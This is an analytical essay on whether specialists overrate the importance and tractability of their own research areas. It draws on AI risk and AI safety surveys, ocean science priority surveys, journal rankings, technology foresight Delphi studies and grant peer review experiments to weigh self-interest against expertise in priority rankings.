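In the Delphi survey of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts declared which of 24 risks they had expertise in, then rated the severity of only those risks by spreading 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The severity ranking therefore has the same limitation as the 2025 survey, because experts did not rate risks outside their declared expertise.

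The repeated rounds may have reinforced any bias shared by experts on the same risk. When rating a risk's severity, participants saw answers and written reasons between rounds only from people who had claimed expertise in that risk. An expert on AI-enabled fraud could learn that other fraud experts were less worried, but not how worried weapons experts were about fraud.

In a separate question, the surveyors showed every expert all 24 risks and asked them to choose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years, so they had to prioritize. Both insiders and outsiders answered, and the surveyors knew which areas each expert had claimed expertise in, so they had the data needed to calculate an own-field gap.

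The two rankings differ in places. Competition among AI developers and states came second in the insiders' severity ranking but was not among the whole panel's top five concerns, which is what one would expect if people who study competition overrate its dangers. Excessive reliance on AI showed the opposite pattern, ranking twentieth on severity and eighth among the panel's concerns. Insiders there seem less alarmed than everyone else, although the questions were different. The severity scale counted harms such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic institutions, while respondents could be concerned for any reason. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks outside their expertise because those risks were prominent, or may have cared about harms that the scale misses.

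The risks with the most specialists did not rank highest, which suggests that people did not mostly vote for their own subject. According to the supplement by Saeri and colleagues, 163 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency or interpretability, more than for any other risk, and 155 claimed expertise in failures of governance. Neither risk was among the top five concerns. The top concern, weapons and cyberattacks, had 84 experts.

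But the panel's idea of expertise was broad. The supplement's figures work out to an average of more than eight risks per person, about a third of the list. With only three votes, most people had to leave out most of the subjects they had claimed, so the number of specialists was unlikely to decide the outcome. Someone who claims eight subjects may know all of them reasonably well but have a career at stake in only one or two. Comparing these insiders with outsiders would therefore reflect knowledge more than self-interest. It would have been better to ask respondents which single risk takes up most of their working time.

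The published totals don't show whether respondents favored their own areas either. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared in 26.8% of the experts' top threes, and about 31% of the panel claimed expertise in them. The paper reports only the combined percentage, which could arise if 40% of those claiming expertise and 21% of the others chose that risk, or if 27% of both groups did.

Saeri and colleagues have made their data public. If the files link each person's declared expertise to their three choices, anyone could quickly calculate the gap for all 24 risks. This would be worthwhile because the panel is varied. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes members ranging from risk managers in financial services to researchers at the British and Korean AI safety institutes. But the result would apply only to worries about risks, and a person can worry about a risk without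 believing that research on it deserves more money. It also wouldn't separate partiality from knowledge.

### Security projects scored in a workshop

Gekker and colleagues published two rankings of projects for protecting AI systems, one by importance and one by cost-effectiveness. Neither list breaks the results down by specialty, so readers cannot compare cybersecurity specialists' views with those of policy specialists.

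The importance and cost-effectiveness lists differ a good deal. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. The project ranked first for importance, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems, is not among the six most cost-effective. A shared library of AI security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Favoritism could have affected either list, since an expert may overrate a favorite project's importance or underrate its difficulty.

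RAND, the research organization whose staff co-wrote the paper, asked independent reviewers to check whether the interviews, the workshop or the scoring could systematically favor people with declared financial or institutional ties. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model's data while it runs, ranked fourth for importance. Nothing suggests that its specialists pushed it there, but the reviewers were not checking for that kind of bias.

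Every project on the list concerns security, so the scores also can't show whether security specialists overrate security compared with interpretability or oversight. The specialists might rate the listed projects fairly against each other but, as a group, overestimate the value of the whole field. A funder who picked the top ten projects from this list and the top ten areas from another would be comparing scores from two groups that rated nothing in common.

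### Why outsiders are hard to find

An older survey shows that assigning topics to raters at random is practical. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported answers from 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each rated the importance of managing five issues, such as data privacy or the safety of autonomous vehicles, drawn at random from a list of 13. Respondents could not choose their topics, and each issue should have received around 200 ratings, compared with an average of five per area in the 2025 survey.

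In the breakdowns that Zhang and colleagues discuss, answers can differ a great deal by background. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers who had been undergraduates in China gave an average of 2.26 to reducing the risks of competition between the United States and China over AI, while those who had studied in Europe gave 1.59. But the groups are defined by characteristics such as gender and country of study, not by research specialty. Zhang and colleagues could have coded each respondent's specialty from published papers without adding a survey question, much as they looked up citation counts and workplaces from public sources.

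Researchers like these would make a poor outside comparison group for a ranking of AI safety research, however, because many of them barely know the areas. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compared what 111 AI experts knew about safety and about machine learning in general. About 9% of them, roughly ten people, were safety researchers. Most respondents did not know what scalable oversight was or were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as money or computing power. The safety researchers knew less than the others about some difficult machine learning concepts. Of these surveys, this one comes closest to a group comparison, but it compares safety researchers with everyone else, and on familiarity with ideas rather than research priorities.

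If academics outside the field rated scalable oversight a point lower than insiders did, the most likely reason would be that they had never come across it. A better comparison group is safety researchers from other areas, such as a control specialist rating interpretability, who know enough to judge but have less at stake. There are few of them, and only about one in ten of the researchers O'Brien and colleagues invited answered their survey.

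With so few people, a survey could measure the average gap across all areas much better than the gap in any one of them. Suppose the 53 respondents had each rated their own areas and several others, and that ratings of an area typically differ from its average by one point. For an area with four insiders and 49 outsiders, the standard error of the gap would be about half a point, so a true gap of that size could not be distinguished from chance. If the difference between a respondent's ratings of their own areas and of others, adjusted for merit, varied from person to person by about 0.7 points, the standard error of the average over all 53 would be only 0.1. Such a survey could establish whether AI safety researchers as a group rate their own areas higher than outsiders do, but a funder could not learn from it which of the 76 ranked areas had gained the most.

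## What happens when experts in other sciences rate whole fields or technologies?

Other sciences have published surveys that show how specialists and outsiders rated the same list, which AI safety lacks. Respondents judged whole topics or technologies, as they would in a ranking of AI safety areas, rather than single grant proposals. In most of these surveys, researchers gave higher marks to their own discipline's topics, by amounts that varied widely between groups. Technology experts also tend to expect too much progress, which is a separate error from overrating a topic's importance.

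### Which questions ocean scientists put first

Rudd (2014), in *Scientists' perspectives on global ocean research priorities*, reported how 2,187 scientists ranked 67 research questions about the ocean. Each respondent saw 36 screens of four questions and picked the most and least important on each. From these choices, Rudd estimated how likely each person was to pick each question as the most important of all 67. The scores add up to 100, so a question would get about 1.5 if people chose at random. Respondents had to choose between questions, so a tendency to rate everything highly does not affect the results.

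The sample contained 1,429 ecological scientists, 604 physical scientists and 154 social scientists. The three groups' median scores differed significantly on 66 of the 67 questions. In a sample this large, a significance test detects even slight differences, so the scores themselves are more informative.

| Question | Physical | Ecological | Social | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined effect of many pressures on marine life | 3.28 | 3.65 | 2.68 | 1 |
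| Long-term data on temperature, currents and chemistry | 3.69 | 2.56 | 0.97 | 5 |
| What biodiversity contributes to ecosystems | 1.92 | 3.09 | 1.39 | 6 |
| Changes in the large-scale circulation of the ocean | 3.14 | 1.40 | 0.39 | 17 |
| How to manage coral reefs | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.20 | 18 |
| Costs and benefits of regulation, markets and stewardship | 0.34 | 0.41 | 2.85 | 57 |
| Jobs that ocean research could create | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 67 |

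The calculation from the interpretability and evaluations example also works for ocean circulation, a question for physical scientists, and biodiversity, a question for ecologists. Physical scientists scored circulation 1.22 higher than biodiversity, and ecologists scored biodiversity 1.69 higher than circulation. The gap is half the sum of these two differences, about 1.5, which is as much as a question would score by chance. The gap between ecologists and social scientists is larger, at 2.1, based on biodiversity and the question about regulation and markets.

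The size of the gap depends on which questions one compares. Physical scientists gave 3.69 to long-term ocean data and 1.73 to a question about biodiversity around the globe, while ecologists gave them 2.56 and 2.62. The gap for that pair is only 1.0. The true differences may be somewhat larger than these figures, because Rudd's method estimates each person's scores partly from the average of the whole sample, which pulls the scores closer together.

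Social scientists rated some questions in their own field low. They gave 0.80 to a question about what information would help people choose sustainable seafood and 0.69 to one about people's growing distance from nature, both well below the score expected by chance. Like the other two groups, they ranked job creation last. If they had acted only out of loyalty to their field, they would have spread their support more evenly, so they must also have judged the questions individually.

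Rudd suggests that disciplines may judge importance differently, which could explain the gap without loyalty to one's own field. Natural scientists mostly study how the ocean works, while many social scientists also study how people should manage it and how values change. A social scientist may therefore rank a question about regulation highly because it bears directly on what governments do. Respondents picked the question they considered "most important", so each discipline could apply its own standard. A shared definition of importance, such as the one in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, should narrow the gap.

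A discipline is also much broader than a specialty. A physical scientist who ranks ocean circulation highly may work on sea ice and have nothing to gain from more funding for circulation research. The gaps in the table therefore reflect shared training as well as self-interest, and Rudd's categories cannot separate the two. People who work on a question themselves might rate it even higher than others in their discipline do.

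Rudd's survey shows that surveyors can ask every respondent about every item on a long list. Its respondents took a median of 50 minutes, whereas rating all 20 categories in the 2025 survey would have taken more than three hours. If each item appeared twice, as in Rudd's survey, the 76 areas that O'Brien and colleagues ranked would need 38 screens of four items each. Rudd's survey was still tiring, however. About 15% of the people contacted finished it, and another 10% started it but gave up.

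In an earlier survey, *Scientists’ prioritization of global coastal research questions*, Rudd and Lawton (2013) had 592 scientists rank 20 questions about coasts, then sorted the scientists into eight groups based only on the pattern of their answers. They next tested whether discipline, age, gender, career length, employer or publications predicted which group a scientist was in. The differences between groups were largely disciplinary. One group, for example, ranked human health and coastal policy high and the management of fish stocks low, and another had nearly the opposite priorities.

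The groups disagreed most about questions that ranked fairly low overall, and less about the leading ones. Similarly, in the 2014 survey, physical and ecological scientists shared seven of their top ten questions. If AI safety researchers behave the same way, a funder can trust the top few areas on a list more than the order of those in the middle. That helps little if the funder can afford to reach the middle, or if a field has few specialists. For example, social scientists studying the ocean ranked the question about regulation and markets fifth, but it ranked 57th overall because they made up only 7% of the sample.

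### Where discipline seems to matter less

Other surveys of marine scientists found more agreement. *What are the major global threats and impacts in marine environments* (2016), an email survey of leading academics, found that marine scientists across disciplines largely agree on the main threats to the sea. This result is compatible with Rudd's, because people can agree about a threat and still disagree about which research would help against it. The agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since comparing specialties will not reveal a threat that the whole profession overrates.

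The clearest contrary evidence comes from a study of priorities for coral reef research. Researchers and people who use their findings weighed possible priorities using Q method, which groups people by how they sort a set of statements. Participants fell into four schools of thought, which differed partly over how science should interact with policy. Disciplinary training did not appear to be a major influence. This fits Rudd's survey, where managing coral reefs was the only question on which the three disciplines did not differ significantly.

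One reason may be that everyone in the study already cared about reefs, and among people who share a subject, outlook could easily matter more than training. The equivalent in AI safety would be a disagreement between people who expect a sudden catastrophe and people who worry about gradual harms, with interpretability and evaluations researchers on both sides. A survey that recorded only research areas would not show that division.

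Even in that study, some participants saw a role for self-interest, saying that professional expediency kept some researchers from pursuing topics outside their specialty or urging others to pursue them. A researcher who avoids recommending unfamiliar topics will seem to favor their own, whatever they privately think of the alternatives.

Priorities also follow people's occupations. In *Ocean research priorities*, Mason, Rudd and Crowder (2017) compared scientists, policymakers and fishers in the United States. Ocean acidification, cumulative impacts, restoration and bycatch (the accidental catching of other species) were among the top ten priorities for scientists and stakeholder groups. But scientists leaned toward acidification and protected areas, and policymakers toward habitat restoration, bycatch and precaution. People from the fishing industry wanted policymakers to use local ecological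 knowledge, the kind they have themselves. In Rudd's survey of scientists, a question about combining such knowledge with science ranked 54th. The fishers may have been promoting their own expertise, or the scientists may have undervalued expertise they lacked.

### Academic journals and the raters who read them

Journal rankings allow a more direct test, because surveyors can compare a rater's research interests with the subject of each journal. *Diversity in economics* (Axarloglou and Theoharakis) studied how 2,103 economists perceived journal quality and noted that such perceptions play an important role in hiring and promotion. Researchers therefore have some reason to want journals in their own area to rank highly.

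Serenko and Bontis (2018), in *A critical evaluation of expert survey-based journal rankings*, used two surveys to test whether raters favor journals in their preferred areas. One covered journals on knowledge management and intellectual capital (how organizations use what their people know), and the other covered journals on digital health. Raters did favor journals in their preferred areas, but the size of the effect varied. It could be very strong among researchers who study intellectual capital and nonexistent among those who study the human side of knowledge management.

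This unevenness gives some reason to doubt O'Brien and colleagues' argument that bias is more uniform when specialists rate their own areas. The journal raters worked in neighboring specialties and answered the same kind of question, but their bias ranged from strong to none. AI safety areas are at least as varied, and the journal results give no reason to expect that researchers in cyber evaluations and in scalable oversight would overrate their own work by the same amount.

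In the digital health survey, researchers interested in management rated management journals above clinical ones, but researchers interested in clinical topics did not rate clinical journals above management ones. Serenko and Bontis conclude that the clinical researchers are not biased. That may be true, but as with the interpretability and evaluation researchers, the same pattern would appear if both groups were equally biased and the management journals really were better.

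Serenko and Bontis think people favor journals in their own area because they know those journals best. They consider this bias a reason for caution, but not a fatal flaw. In AI safety, familiarity might affect ratings more among researchers from outside the field than among safety researchers who rate one another's work.

### How researchers see their own field's conduct

Researchers also think well of their own field when no ranking or grant depends on the answer. Amanda Lindkvist, Lina Koppel and Gustav Tinghög of Linköping University in Sweden sent a questionnaire to more than 33,000 researchers and received about 11,000 responses. According to Neuroscience News' *Researchers Overrate Their Ethical Practices*, one question was how well the respondent's field follows good research practice, such as reporting methods and results openly, compared with other fields. Of those who answered,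 63% rated their field about average, 29% better and 8% worse.

On average, researchers in every academic field rated their own field's conduct above that of other fields, and the effect was strongest in medicine. They cannot all be right, just as the five specialists dividing $50 million could not. Knowing their own field better probably doesn't explain this, because people who know little about other fields have no reason to assume that researchers there behave worse. Respondents may have been more ethical than those who ignored the questionnaire, but the study's researchers thought this was unlikely to affect how people saw their field as a whole.

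Respondents favored their own fields moderately, with nearly two-thirds claiming no advantage for their field. They rated themselves more generously, as 44% said they behaved better than colleagues in the same field and only 1% said worse. Good conduct also affects people's self-respect in a way that the importance of a research area may not. The survey therefore shows that people can favor their own field without a financial motive, but it gives a poor estimate of how large the effect would be in a ranking of priorities.

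### Optimism about what research can achieve

Half of the promise score is importance and the other half is tractability, which depends on how much progress a respondent expects. The best evidence on these expectations comes from national technology surveys. Tichy compared respondents to the German and Austrian surveys by how well they said they knew each topic. Optimism rose with claimed knowledge, and those who claimed the most were the most hopeful about whether a technology would become reality, how innovative it was, and the chances of leading in its commercial use.

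Tichy's result is evidence about how experts judge tractability. It does not show that they inflate importance, because none of these judgments concerns how much a technology matters to society. The result also goes against the idea that insiders will be pessimistic because years of slow work have taught them how hard a problem is. Such experience may well have made some of Tichy's experts more cautious, but it didn't outweigh the effect of their involvement.

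Among people with the highest self-rated knowledge, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Self-interest could explain this difference, because companies gain the most when others believe in their technology, but business may simply attract optimists. A similar study in AI safety would compare how researchers at AI companies and those at universities or government institutes rate the same area.

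The optimism was also greater for the least pioneering innovations and for organizational ones. The technical problems with these are often nearly solved, and the remaining task is to persuade people to change how they work. This fits Tichy's explanation that experts underestimate how hard it is to get a technology adopted. Adoption is also the harder part in many areas of AI safety. For example, a monitoring method that catches misbehavior in a laboratory reduces harm only if companies run it on the systems they sell.

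A smaller survey found a similar pattern. DiSantostefano, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Research Priorities to Increase Confidence in and Acceptance of Health Preference Research*, asked people who study or use patients' preferences about medical treatments to judge 19 research topics. Respondents from outside universities were more likely than academics to call a topic too difficult or impossible to study. Academics were more hopeful about what research could do, and more of them had organized, designed or managed such a study (76%, compared with 54% of the others).

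Academics tended to rank methodological and less studied topics higher, such as whether one population's preferences apply to another, while respondents from companies, regulators and patient organizations tended to rank practical ones higher, such as guidance on choosing a method. Self-interest could have contributed, since less studied topics also offer academics more chances to publish something new, but DiSantostefano and colleagues attribute the difference to each group's needs and experience. Only 66 people completed the ranking and the researchers ran no significance tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The groups agreed on most of the lowest-ranked topics.

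Japan has run national technology surveys since the 1970s, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened. HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* describes a check of 647 observations on 167 transport topics, from high-speed rail to autonomous vehicles. About a quarter of the forecasts came true. Accuracy was lowest for technologies in the middle of their development, when people first put them to practical use or begin to improve them.

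The researchers at HSE, a university in Moscow, mainly blame the errors on the slow pace of change in transport and the limits of the survey method. Their comparison of forecasts with outcomes shows that a whole panel can misjudge feasibility badly. They didn't compare insiders with outsiders, so the result doesn't show that specialists did worse than anyone else. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts’ Confidence*, likewise describe overconfidence as a persistent problem in expert forecasts of energy technologies. If everyone on a panel is too hopeful, removing the insiders will correct only part of the error.

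Unlike inflated importance, undue optimism about progress would raise the promise score most for areas the rater already considers important. An extra half point for tractability would add 2.25 to the score of an area rated 4.5 for importance, but only 1.0 to that of an area rated 2.0. If AI safety specialists resemble Tichy's experts, their scores would have this bias, and a funder relying on them would expect more from $10 million than it can deliver.

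### Why a second round may not cure bias

Many of these technology surveys use the Delphi method, whose second round should help people correct their mistakes, but the available evidence on second rounds is not encouraging. According to the 2020 review *Expert biases in technology foresight*, researchers in the field have considered expert biases less often than forecasters have.

Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025), in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, analyzed five national surveys from Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Russia. Ratings of importance shifted systematically between the first and second rounds, and in most cases the answers became more spread out. According to *Delphi Paradox*, HSE University's summary of the study, importance ratings rose, and so did estimates of how long the topics would take to become reality. The experts apparently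 came to see the topics as more important but further off, which is another reason to treat importance and feasibility separately.

Showing raters the group's average cannot remove a bias that much of the group shares. Suppose six interpretability researchers and four outsiders rate the importance of interpretability. As in the earlier example, the insiders give it 4.5 and the outsiders 3.8. The table shows the first round and two possible second rounds.

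| | Insiders | Outsiders | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 4.50 | 3.80 | 4.22 | 0.70 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 4.36 | 4.01 | 4.22 | 0.35 |
| Only the insiders move, raising their ratings by 0.4 | 4.90 | 3.80 | 4.46 | 1.10 |

If everyone moves toward the average, the panel looks more united but the average stays at 4.22. Any bias in it remains, and the gap that might have revealed the bias is half as large. The outsiders may have given up a more accurate view. A Delphi survey that worked as intended would produce this result if respondents learned only what the others thought.

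Sokolov and colleagues instead found higher ratings and more disagreement. Insiders can produce both, as in the last row of the table, by raising their own rating to pull up the average when their topic scores lower than they hoped. Dropout between rounds could have the same effect, since those who stay may care most about their topics. The researchers point to distortions including overconfidence, pressure from authoritative opinions, group solidarity and badly worded questions.

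*Self Interest and Scientists* (2016), an abstract from a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, offers more direct evidence that self-interest drives some of the change. It reports that Russian and Japanese experts, under certain circumstances, changed their answers over time in ways that consistently favored their personal interests. Such shifts would make a second round harmful, but the abstract does not specify the circumstances, the number of experts or the size of the shift. Sokolov and colleagues also used Russian and Japanese surveys, so the two findings may not be independent.

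Of the Japanese transport forecasts, 26.4% proved correct in the first round and 23.4% in the second. Chance may explain the small drop, but there is no sign that the second round improved accuracy. Olesia Maibakh, one of the researchers, suggested that feedback may suppress unconventional answers that are right, and proposed replacing the second round with meetings where experts discuss why they disagree.

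How surveyors run the rounds probably matters a good deal. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, attribute much of the doubt about the Delphi method to researchers' freedom in designing it. Large national surveys seldom ask for written reasons, so respondents learn that others disagree but not why. Saeri and colleagues did circulate reasons in their survey of AI risks, but only among experts on the same risk.

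A rise in importance ratings between rounds would change a ranking if the people with most at stake raised their own topics, but not if every topic rose equally. A surveyor can check which happened by recording each respondent's specialty and comparing the two rounds. The own-field gap should be measured in the first round, before respondents have seen anyone else's answers.

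## Why do reviewers sometimes mark down work close to their own?

Scientists who judged whole topics mostly rated topics in their own discipline higher than outsiders did. But reviewers of individual grant proposals have sometimes given lower scores to the work they know best, although Li found the opposite at the NIH. Boudreau and colleagues provide the most careful evidence for this harshness, from an experiment they ran within a real grant competition.

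### A grant competition run as an experiment

An American medical school wanted to fund research on endocrine diseases, which affect the body's hormones. Its administrators let the researchers redesign the first round of the grant competition, which asked for ideas and hypotheses. The call drew 150 single-author proposals, averaging about six pages. Twelve winners would receive $2,500 each and a better chance in a second round worth $1 million.

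The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the school's faculty. About a third had published on endocrine disease, another third had not but had a coauthor who had, and the rest had no link to the subject. Each group included junior and senior faculty in roughly equal numbers. The evaluators averaged 101 publications, about ten times as many as the applicants.

The researchers randomly divided the proposals into ten blocks of 15 and randomly assigned each evaluator one block. This produced 2,130 scores, about 14 per proposal. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it. They scored each proposal's likely impact on patients, care or research from 1 to 10, and the average score was 5.7.

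In ordinary reviewing, staff match proposals to reviewers, so specialists may receive better or worse proposals than other reviewers. Here proposals were assigned at random, so differences in proposal quality cannot explain why close and distant evaluators scored differently.

### How to measure intellectual distance

Whether someone has published on a disease is a crude measure of how well they know a particular proposal. For a finer measure, the researchers used the subject headings that librarians assign to medical papers, a fixed vocabulary of 26,579 terms. A professional librarian gave each proposal about 12 headings on average, and the researchers counted how many of each evaluator's papers carried each heading.

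They then compared the two lists using the cosine, a standard measure of overlap. To calculate it, they multiplied the matching entries, added the results, and divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. (A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) The cosine is 0 if the lists share no headings and 1 if they have the same headings in the same proportions.

Suppose a proposal has three headings: insulin resistance, obesity and mice. One evaluator has eight papers on insulin resistance and six on obesity. Another has three papers on mice and four on heart failure.

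- First evaluator: (8 + 6) ÷ (√3 × √(8² + 6²)) = 14 ÷ 17.3 = 0.81
- Second evaluator: 3 ÷ (√3 × √(3² + 4²)) = 3 ÷ 8.7 = 0.35

The first evaluator is closer to the proposal, even though neither covers all of it. Boudreau and colleagues ranked all 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs this way and converted the ranks to percentiles, from 1 (closest) to 100 (most distant). They got similar results with other measures, including a count of shared subjects.

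The measure captures only shared subject matter. Two people with the same headings would have the same cosine similarity even if they were rivals or belonged to opposing schools of thought.

### How much harsher the insiders were

Evaluators gave higher scores to work further from their own.

| Comparison | Extra points from the more distant evaluator | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who had not published on endocrine disease, compared with those who had | 0.37 | 0.12 |
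| Most distant evaluator compared with the closest, for the same proposal | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| The same, also allowing for each evaluator's general severity | 0.86 | 0.33 |

The last row matters most for own-field favoring because it compares each evaluator's scores for close proposals with their scores for distant ones, which cancels out general strictness. The own-field gap is still negative, but the standard error is large enough that a gap of anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 points would fit the data.

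The 0.86 points is about a third of the standard deviation of scores, which was 2.6, and about half of the 1.7 points that remain after allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators. However, the 0.86 compares the two ends of the scale. A proposal's closest evaluator was at the 13th percentile on average, and the typical one was at the 50th, so using the closest evaluator instead of a typical one would lower a score by only about 0.3 points.

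The researchers also ranked the proposals using only the closest evaluator's score for each. Proposals moved by an average of 31.8 places from the ranking by all evaluators, and the top 25 moved by an average of 23.8. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average, so these two were only moderately similar. Distance probably explains only part of the movement. Evaluators disagreed so much about the same proposal that using any one person's score instead of 14 would have reshuffled the list considerably.

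### Noise, private interest or noticing more faults

Boudreau and colleagues tested three explanations. One is that evaluators who know less about a subject make larger errors. Their scores should then be more scattered than the specialists' scores but have the same average. Instead, the average rose with distance, and the scatter did not change detectably. Distant evaluators might also have marked proposals down to be safe when unsure, but their scores were higher on average than the specialists'.

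Evaluators who wanted their own topic to prosper would have scored work close to their own higher. Self-interest could still explain the lower scores if evaluators were marking down rivals, so the researchers looked for other signs of rivalry.

- A rival should be hardest on the very closest proposals, but scores rose steadily with distance, with no sudden drop at the near end.
- A proposal that is both close and novel should be the most threatening, but evaluators did not treat such proposals in a detectably different way.
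- Some people should be more strategic than others, but nearly all evaluators seem to have leaned the same way. Seniority, years since graduation and gender made no detectable difference.

The researchers also found that the most novel proposals, those with combinations of subject headings rarely or never seen in the literature, scored lower. They argue that evaluators protecting their own interests would see conventional work as close to their own, just like work on their own subject, and so would have scored both kinds higher or both lower. This argument is weaker than the others because the estimated penalty for novelty was 2.67 points with a long list of statistical controls, but only 0.25, with a standard error of 0.20, without them.

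The remaining explanation is that people judge with limited attention and knowledge, and specialists notice more than others, mostly faults. Boudreau and colleagues reached it mainly by elimination. They analyzed scores and did not count the faults evaluators noticed. However, when they removed random variation from the specialists' scores, the specialists' ranking of the better proposals differed more from the group's. This suggests that the specialists saw something real that others missed, but without later results nobody can tell whether they were right.

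### Does the experiment rule out self-interest?

The experiment makes it unlikely that evaluators favored their own subject strongly enough to outweigh their criticism of it, but they could still have favored it somewhat. If noticing faults lowered insiders' scores by 1.5 points and loyalty to the subject raised them by 0.6, their scores would still be 0.9 points lower overall, which is the direction Boudreau and colleagues observed.

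The tests for rivalry were also weak. The comparisons by novelty, seniority and gender used only 689 of the 2,130 pairs, because the researchers had full information only on applicants from the host university. The estimated difference in the distance effect between the least and most novel proposals was −0.38 points, with a standard error of 1.06. This was not statistically significant, but with so few pairs the true difference could be nearly as large as the distance effect itself, in either direction.

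The competition also gave evaluators few reasons to act on self-interest. Most applicants were much more junior, so few could have been serious rivals. The school had already set aside the money for endocrine disease, so an endocrinologist who marked down a weak proposal took nothing away from the field. But someone who gives their own area a low mark when ranking research areas may send money elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows how specialists treat proposals within their field, but not whether they would argue for their field against others.

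### The same pattern when reviewers know the applicant

Grant reviewers usually know whose proposal they are reading. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, analyzed 1,450 reviews of 725 applications to a biomedical funding program. Two reviewers judged each application without discussing it. The applications were much more substantial than those in the medical school's competition, with a median budget of $1.4 million.

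Reviewers scored scientific merit from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They also rated their own expertise from 1, for work in their specific area of active research, to 5, for work unrelated to their discipline. Reviewers scored applications 0.15 points better for each standard deviation less expert they rated themselves, with a standard error of 0.02. Over the whole range of expertise, the difference was 0.84 points, nearly one standard deviation of the merit scores.

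Few of the reviewers were real outsiders, because staff chose them for their knowledge. About 90% rated their own expertise at 2.0 or better, which means the application was at least in their general area of research. Only about 40 reviews came from people who placed the application outside that area. Between 1.0 and 2.0, where most reviews fall, merit scores differ by only about 0.3 points. So Gallo and colleagues mostly compared reviewers who worked close to the topic with reviewers who worked slightly further from it. In AI safety, this would be like comparing how debate researchers and other scalable oversight researchers judge a proposal on debate.

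This result is weaker evidence of causation than the experiment's result. Most reviewers judged only one application, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of general strictness, and people who call themselves experts may be stricter in general. Criticizing an application may also make reviewers feel more expert. Expertise explained only a few percent of the variation in scores.

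When names were visible, junior reviewers' scores depended more on expertise than senior reviewers' scores did, and scores for junior applicants depended on it more than scores for senior applicants did. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may know an applicant's record and let it soften their criticism of the plan. Reviewers may therefore mark down close work less when they know and respect the person who proposed it. But the effect of expertise was not detectably different when both the reviewer and the applicant were senior, although such pairs are the most likely to know each other.

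Gallo and colleagues also found that scores varied more among reviewers with more expertise. This could reflect self-interest, since Boudreau and colleagues had treated the lack of extra variation for close work as evidence against it. Gallo and colleagues suggest instead that reviewers' scores differ more for poor applications than for good ones, and experts give more poor scores. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

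Other reviewers have favored work close to their own. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) reports that applicants for radio telescope time gave better-than-average rankings to proposals near their own expertise.

### Why faults weigh more than merits

Experts should notice more merits as well as more faults in work close to their own. They could still score it lower if a fault counts for more than a merit. Suppose each merit adds 1 point and each fault subtracts 1.5. An outsider who sees three merits and one fault gives a score of 1.5, while an insider who sees two more of each gives 0.5.

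Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested how negative information affects reviewers in two experiments in medical grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw made-up scores attributed to other reviewers. They could then change their own score, on a scale that ran to 8 in one experiment and 9 in the other.

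Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. This difference is less certain than it looks, because evaluators who started near the top or bottom of the scale could be shown scores that differed from theirs in only one direction. Among those who started in the middle, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up, too similar to tell which effect is larger. Adjusting for each person's starting score widened the difference again, to 0.66 down and 0.50 up.

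In the second experiment, evaluators also explained their decisions. One lowered a score for a proposed study of gut bacteria from 5 to 3 after seeing scores of 1 to 3, objecting that the applicants had not explained how they would separate the disease's effect on the bacteria from another influence. About 85% of the comments from evaluators who saw scores lower than their own discussed the proposal itself, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after similar ones. Most of the other comments were like "I stand by my initial score."

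Lane and colleagues conclude that seeing low scores makes evaluators look for weaknesses they had missed. The evaluators' comments support this, but people who lower a score also need a reason to give, so they may have found some of the faults afterward to justify the change. Some evaluators may also have worried about seeming too lenient, although everyone was anonymous.

None of this is specific to insiders, and on average, self-rated expertise made no measurable difference to how much evaluators changed their scores. If everyone gives faults more weight, insiders will tend to give lower scores simply because they know of more faults.

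### Whether the harsher experts are right

An insider who marks down a proposal because of a real flaw is helping the funder. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, checked whether this happens by comparing 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, with later results. Like Boudreau and colleagues, they measured how close each proposal was to the evaluator's publications, but used a language model to compare the texts. They followed the funded projects' publications, citations and wider influence for at least five years.

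The scores of close experts predicted these results, while those of evaluators with average or little expertise did not. Close experts' low scores were generally accurate, which fits the idea that experts notice real faults. But when they gave a high score, they often greatly overestimated how well the project would do, even though this was the area they should have known best.

Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may overestimate how much their own subject matters, look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, or deliberately promote weak proposals in their area. None of these explanations has been tested, so even reviewers whose criticism is sound could be acting out of self-interest.

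Only funded projects have results to check. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could directly check low scores only for proposals that were funded anyway. Proposals that experts kept from being funded might have done better than the experts expected. The foundation also did not assign proposals to reviewers at random, and staff may have sent experts the kinds of proposals that are easier to judge.

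### From single proposals to whole research areas

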